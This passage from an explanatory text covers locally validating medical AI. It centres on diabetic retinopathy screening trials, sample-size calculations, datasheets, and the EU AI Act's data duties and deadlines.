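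Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The program also needed an internet connection, which was slow in several clinics. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

The poor lighting is a covariate shift, since a diseased retina is still diseased in a dim photograph. But the room and the pace of work caused it, so adding well-lit photographs of Thai eyes to the training data would not have solved it. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) reports that the team instead changed the study's rules. Eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patients' records, rather than giving every patient with a rejected image an appointment. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without retraining the program.

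### Later trials and deployments

The trial that ran alongside this fieldwork covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report that the program detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while the retinal specialists who checked its work detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

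It is less clear whether patients benefited. According to the registration of a follow-up trial, Veeva's *Implementation of an integrated system of artificial intelligence and referral tracking*, very few referred patients went to see a doctor. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call the program's expected benefits for care "implied but unproven" and note that specialist treatment may be unavailable even to patients who want it.

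LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Among those who needed a referral, 35.9% of the group screened with AI attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group screened in the usual way. The AI group also received immediate counselling, according to LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, so it's unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from the AI screening itself.

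With attendance rates like these, better accuracy can make little difference by itself. Suppose 100 people have serious disease and 18.2% of those referred attend. A program that detects 90 of the 100 gets about 16 of them to a specialist, and a perfect program gets 18. If attendance rose to 35.9%, the perfect program would get 36 there.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also examines Google's program in everyday use in southern India, where clinics had used it on more than 600,000 people. American ophthalmologists graded 4,537 images, sampled at random about once a quarter. The program recognised 97.0% of the severe cases and graded the rest as moderate, so those patients also got a referral. But it rejected 20.9% of the images, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. Its rejection rate was 32.5% for people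 over 60 and 14.9% for everyone else. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that do not open fully may explain the difference.

A different program had the opposite fault and accepted images it should have rejected. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a test of it on 686 eyes at a public health centre in Moga, in northern India. Human graders could not read the images of 50 eyes, but the program accepted the images of 46 of them. It also detected macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision, in only nine of the 34 eyes that had it. A clinic that compared only rejection rates would have preferred this program to Google's.

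*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot of eye screening in seven clinics serving Pacific communities. One of the two programs considered had been trained on New Zealand images, but tests still found problems with differences in retinal pigmentation. Old hospital software could not share images between services, and staff had to enter each patient's next appointment by hand. Health workers also needed several weeks of on-site support before they could confidently take pictures that the program would accept.

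### Local validation, step by step

Local validation should therefore test the whole service, from the camera to the appointment. The tester first defines which patients will come, who will operate the equipment, and what will happen after each result. A whole country may be too large to treat as one population. In the 2019 Thai study, the share of readable images with at least moderate disease ranged from 6% in one region to 32% in another. If the program's error rates were the same in both, 58% of its positive results would be correct in the first region and 91% in the second.

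Experts then decide the right answer for each case without seeing the system's output. They need to know the local rules. New Zealand, for example, has its own scale for grading eye disease, and Dobson and colleagues explain that most foreign programs use American or British standards that don't map directly onto it. Local graders can be wrong, so the program isn't always at fault when it disagrees with them.

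The experts should check some cases on which the program and the local grader agree. In the 2019 Thai study, specialists mainly reviewed images on which the two disagreed. They then reviewed 5% of the images on which the two had agreed, and found that both were sometimes wrong. After Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues adjusted for these errors, the program's estimated detection rate fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, and the graders' rate fell from 73.4% to 61.1%.

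The tester should draw cases at random from ordinary working days and report rejected images as a separate result. Researchers often drop these images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies excluded unreadable images from their results. Even the Indian check kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

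The tester then reports accuracy for each relevant group, along with the number of true cases in each. In Thailand, the program's unadjusted detection rate ranged from 89.3% in one region to 99.3% in another.

The next step is to choose a threshold for referral, which depends on what the local health service can handle. At the threshold meant for moderate disease, the program would have failed to refer 18 of 398 Thai images showing the most advanced form of retinopathy, compared with 112 at the threshold meant for that advanced form. A region with few specialists might still choose the stricter threshold, to keep appointments for the patients most likely to need treatment. The tester should choose the threshold using one part of the local data and measure its performance on the rest, because a threshold usually looks best on the cases used to choose it. Brant and colleagues say that each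 institution could in principle also adjust the threshold for image quality.

### How many people a test needs

The number of true cases needed to measure a detection rate is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To measure a detection rate of 80% to within five percentage points, the tester needs

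1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 true cases.

Only people with the condition count towards the 246, because the system has nothing to detect in the others. If 2% of people have the condition, the tester must examine about 246 / 0.02 = 12,300 people.

| Margin of error | True cases needed | People, if 10% have the condition | People, if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 620 | 3,100 |
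| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 12,300 |
| 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 34,150 |

These numbers apply to each group, so measuring the rate to within five points separately for men and women takes about 24,600 people. The Indian check examined 4,537 people and found 146 severe cases. Because the rate was close to 100%, that was enough for a fairly precise overall figure, but not for separate figures by age, sex and type of camera.

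Having experts check only some of the cases saves less than it seems to, because it gives a poor estimate of how many true cases the system misses. Suppose a system detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of other people. Among 12,300 people, it flags about 1,402, of whom 197 are true cases, and misses another 49. Experts could check everyone it flagged and a random tenth of the rest, or about 2,500 people. This would measure false alarms well, but the experts would expect to find only about five missed cases, each representing ten. By chance they might find only one and estimate the detection rate at 95%, or find nine and estimate it at 69%.

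Monitoring after launch has the same problem. The Indian samples contained about eight severe cases a quarter. If the detection rate had fallen to 80%, a quarter's sample would still have had a one-in-six chance (0.8⁸) of containing no misses. A clinic can get a faster warning by tracking each day the share of images the program rejects and the share of patients it refers, neither of which requires expert labels. A sudden change may mean a dirty lens, a new camera or different patients. Brant and colleagues add that updates to a program can make it worse, so each update needs a new test.

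Few companies publish such results. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, believe their report was the first large one of its kind for an approved eye-disease program. They recommend that every maker publish a similar report.

### Datasheets and a leaflet for models

A clinic can plan its tests better if it knows how the developer built the system. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that answers a standard set of questions. The questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses are unsuitable, and who maintains it.

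The Brazilian computer scientist Sandra Avila has a similar idea for finished models. She told Carreira in *Quais os limites éticos da inteligência artificial e como evitar vieses discriminatórios?* that models should come with a leaflet like a medicine's, listing what they are suitable for and when not to use them. She gave the example of skin cancer models, which may work less well on Brazilians because most of the available images show white people. Google could state in a leaflet for its eye program that the program rejects about a third of images from people over 60 in southern India. A clinic with many elderly patients could then arrange for specialists to review those images.

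There is some evidence that such documents influence engineers. In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working on a problem with a deliberately troublesome dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. This shows that a datasheet can help people notice a problem, but the study was small and did not observe the engineers in their jobs. Stronger evidence would be that buyers with a datasheet reject unsuitable systems more often, or that fewer patients are harmed by the systems' errors.

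### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these checks a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 covers the data that a provider (the company or body that develops a system) uses for training, validation and testing. The main duties are these:

- The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose.
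- They must have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A combination of datasets can meet this standard.
- They must take account of anything particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires.
- The provider must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data.
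- The provider must set out its assumptions about what the data measure. For a child-protection score, this should include the assumption that removal from home stands for abuse.

Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting of use is presumed to meet the duty about the setting. The presumption does not cover the other duties in Article 10. That limit matters because the first Danish child-protection model used Danish records and still ranked a teenager who skipped school above an infant reported as abused.

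Testers need to know people's ethnicity or disability to measure errors by group, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. As adopted in 2024, the Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers had to control access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, extends the legal basis for this kind of processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

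The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, and postponed many of them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are part of products under EU safety law, it is now 2 August 2028. CMS, a law firm, explains that the dates moved because technical standards and guidance were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

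It is uncertain whether the Act would treat a child-protection score as high-risk. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, does not mention child protection. It does include systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential public assistance and services, and systems that help police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A score like Chile's comes close to the first category because it determines which families a local office contacts to offer help, although choosing whom to contact is not quite the same as deciding who is eligible. The Danish score fits less well, because municipal staff would use it to judge how urgent a notification is. Its developers also describe their work as research, and the Act exempts systems that exist solely for research.

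If a score did fall within Annex III, its provider could not avoid the duties by arguing that the score poses little risk, because the Act allows that argument only for systems that do not profile people.

### A guideline from outside Europe

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Like Article 10, the principles call for data that represent the intended patients. The regulators also ask developers to test a device under clinically relevant conditions, judge how well people and the program perform together, and monitor the device after release.

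These principles are more relevant than Article 10 to the problems in the Thai clinics, which arose from lighting, workload and internet connections, though other parts of the AI Act deal with accuracy, human oversight and monitoring. The bigger difference is that the principles are only guidance, while a provider that ignores Article 10 will be breaking the law once the duties apply.

Neither Article 10 nor the ten principles require proof that patients end up better off. A program could satisfy both in a place where hardly any referred patients reach a doctor. In 2020, MIT Technology Review made the same point about FDA clearance and the CE mark, the European approval that Google relied on in Thailand.

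### Deciding not to deploy

Before testing begins, the people responsible should decide which results would stop the project, such as a detection rate below 75% in any large group. Otherwise, after months of work, they may be tempted to accept whatever figure they get. Avila argues that a system that does not work should be withdrawn while researchers improve it. Japan's government similarly postponed its national child-protection tool.

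Even an accurate system may not be worth using. Screening does little for patients who can't get treatment, and the money might do more good if spent on transport or another eye surgeon. Local validation also can't show whether a child-protection score finds children in danger if the only available labels are the authorities' past decisions.

Refusing a system has drawbacks too, so the fair comparison is with what happens without it. In Thailand, fewer than half of people with diabetes were getting an eye screening each year, and local graders missed more than a quarter of the images with at least moderate disease. A system that rejects a fifth of its images could still be an improvement, as long as somebody looks at the rejected ones.

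A clinic can limit its use of a program instead of refusing it or adopting it fully. It can run the program in the background and compare the results with the staff's decisions before anyone acts on those results. In the 2022 Thai trial, patients received the program's results immediately, but a specialist also checked every image. The checks limited the harm from mistakes but saved the specialists no work. New Zealand kept its project to seven clinics while staff dealt with the problems. Dobson and colleagues believe that a full launch without the pilot would probably have failed, and that people who already had the worst access to care would have been among those affected.
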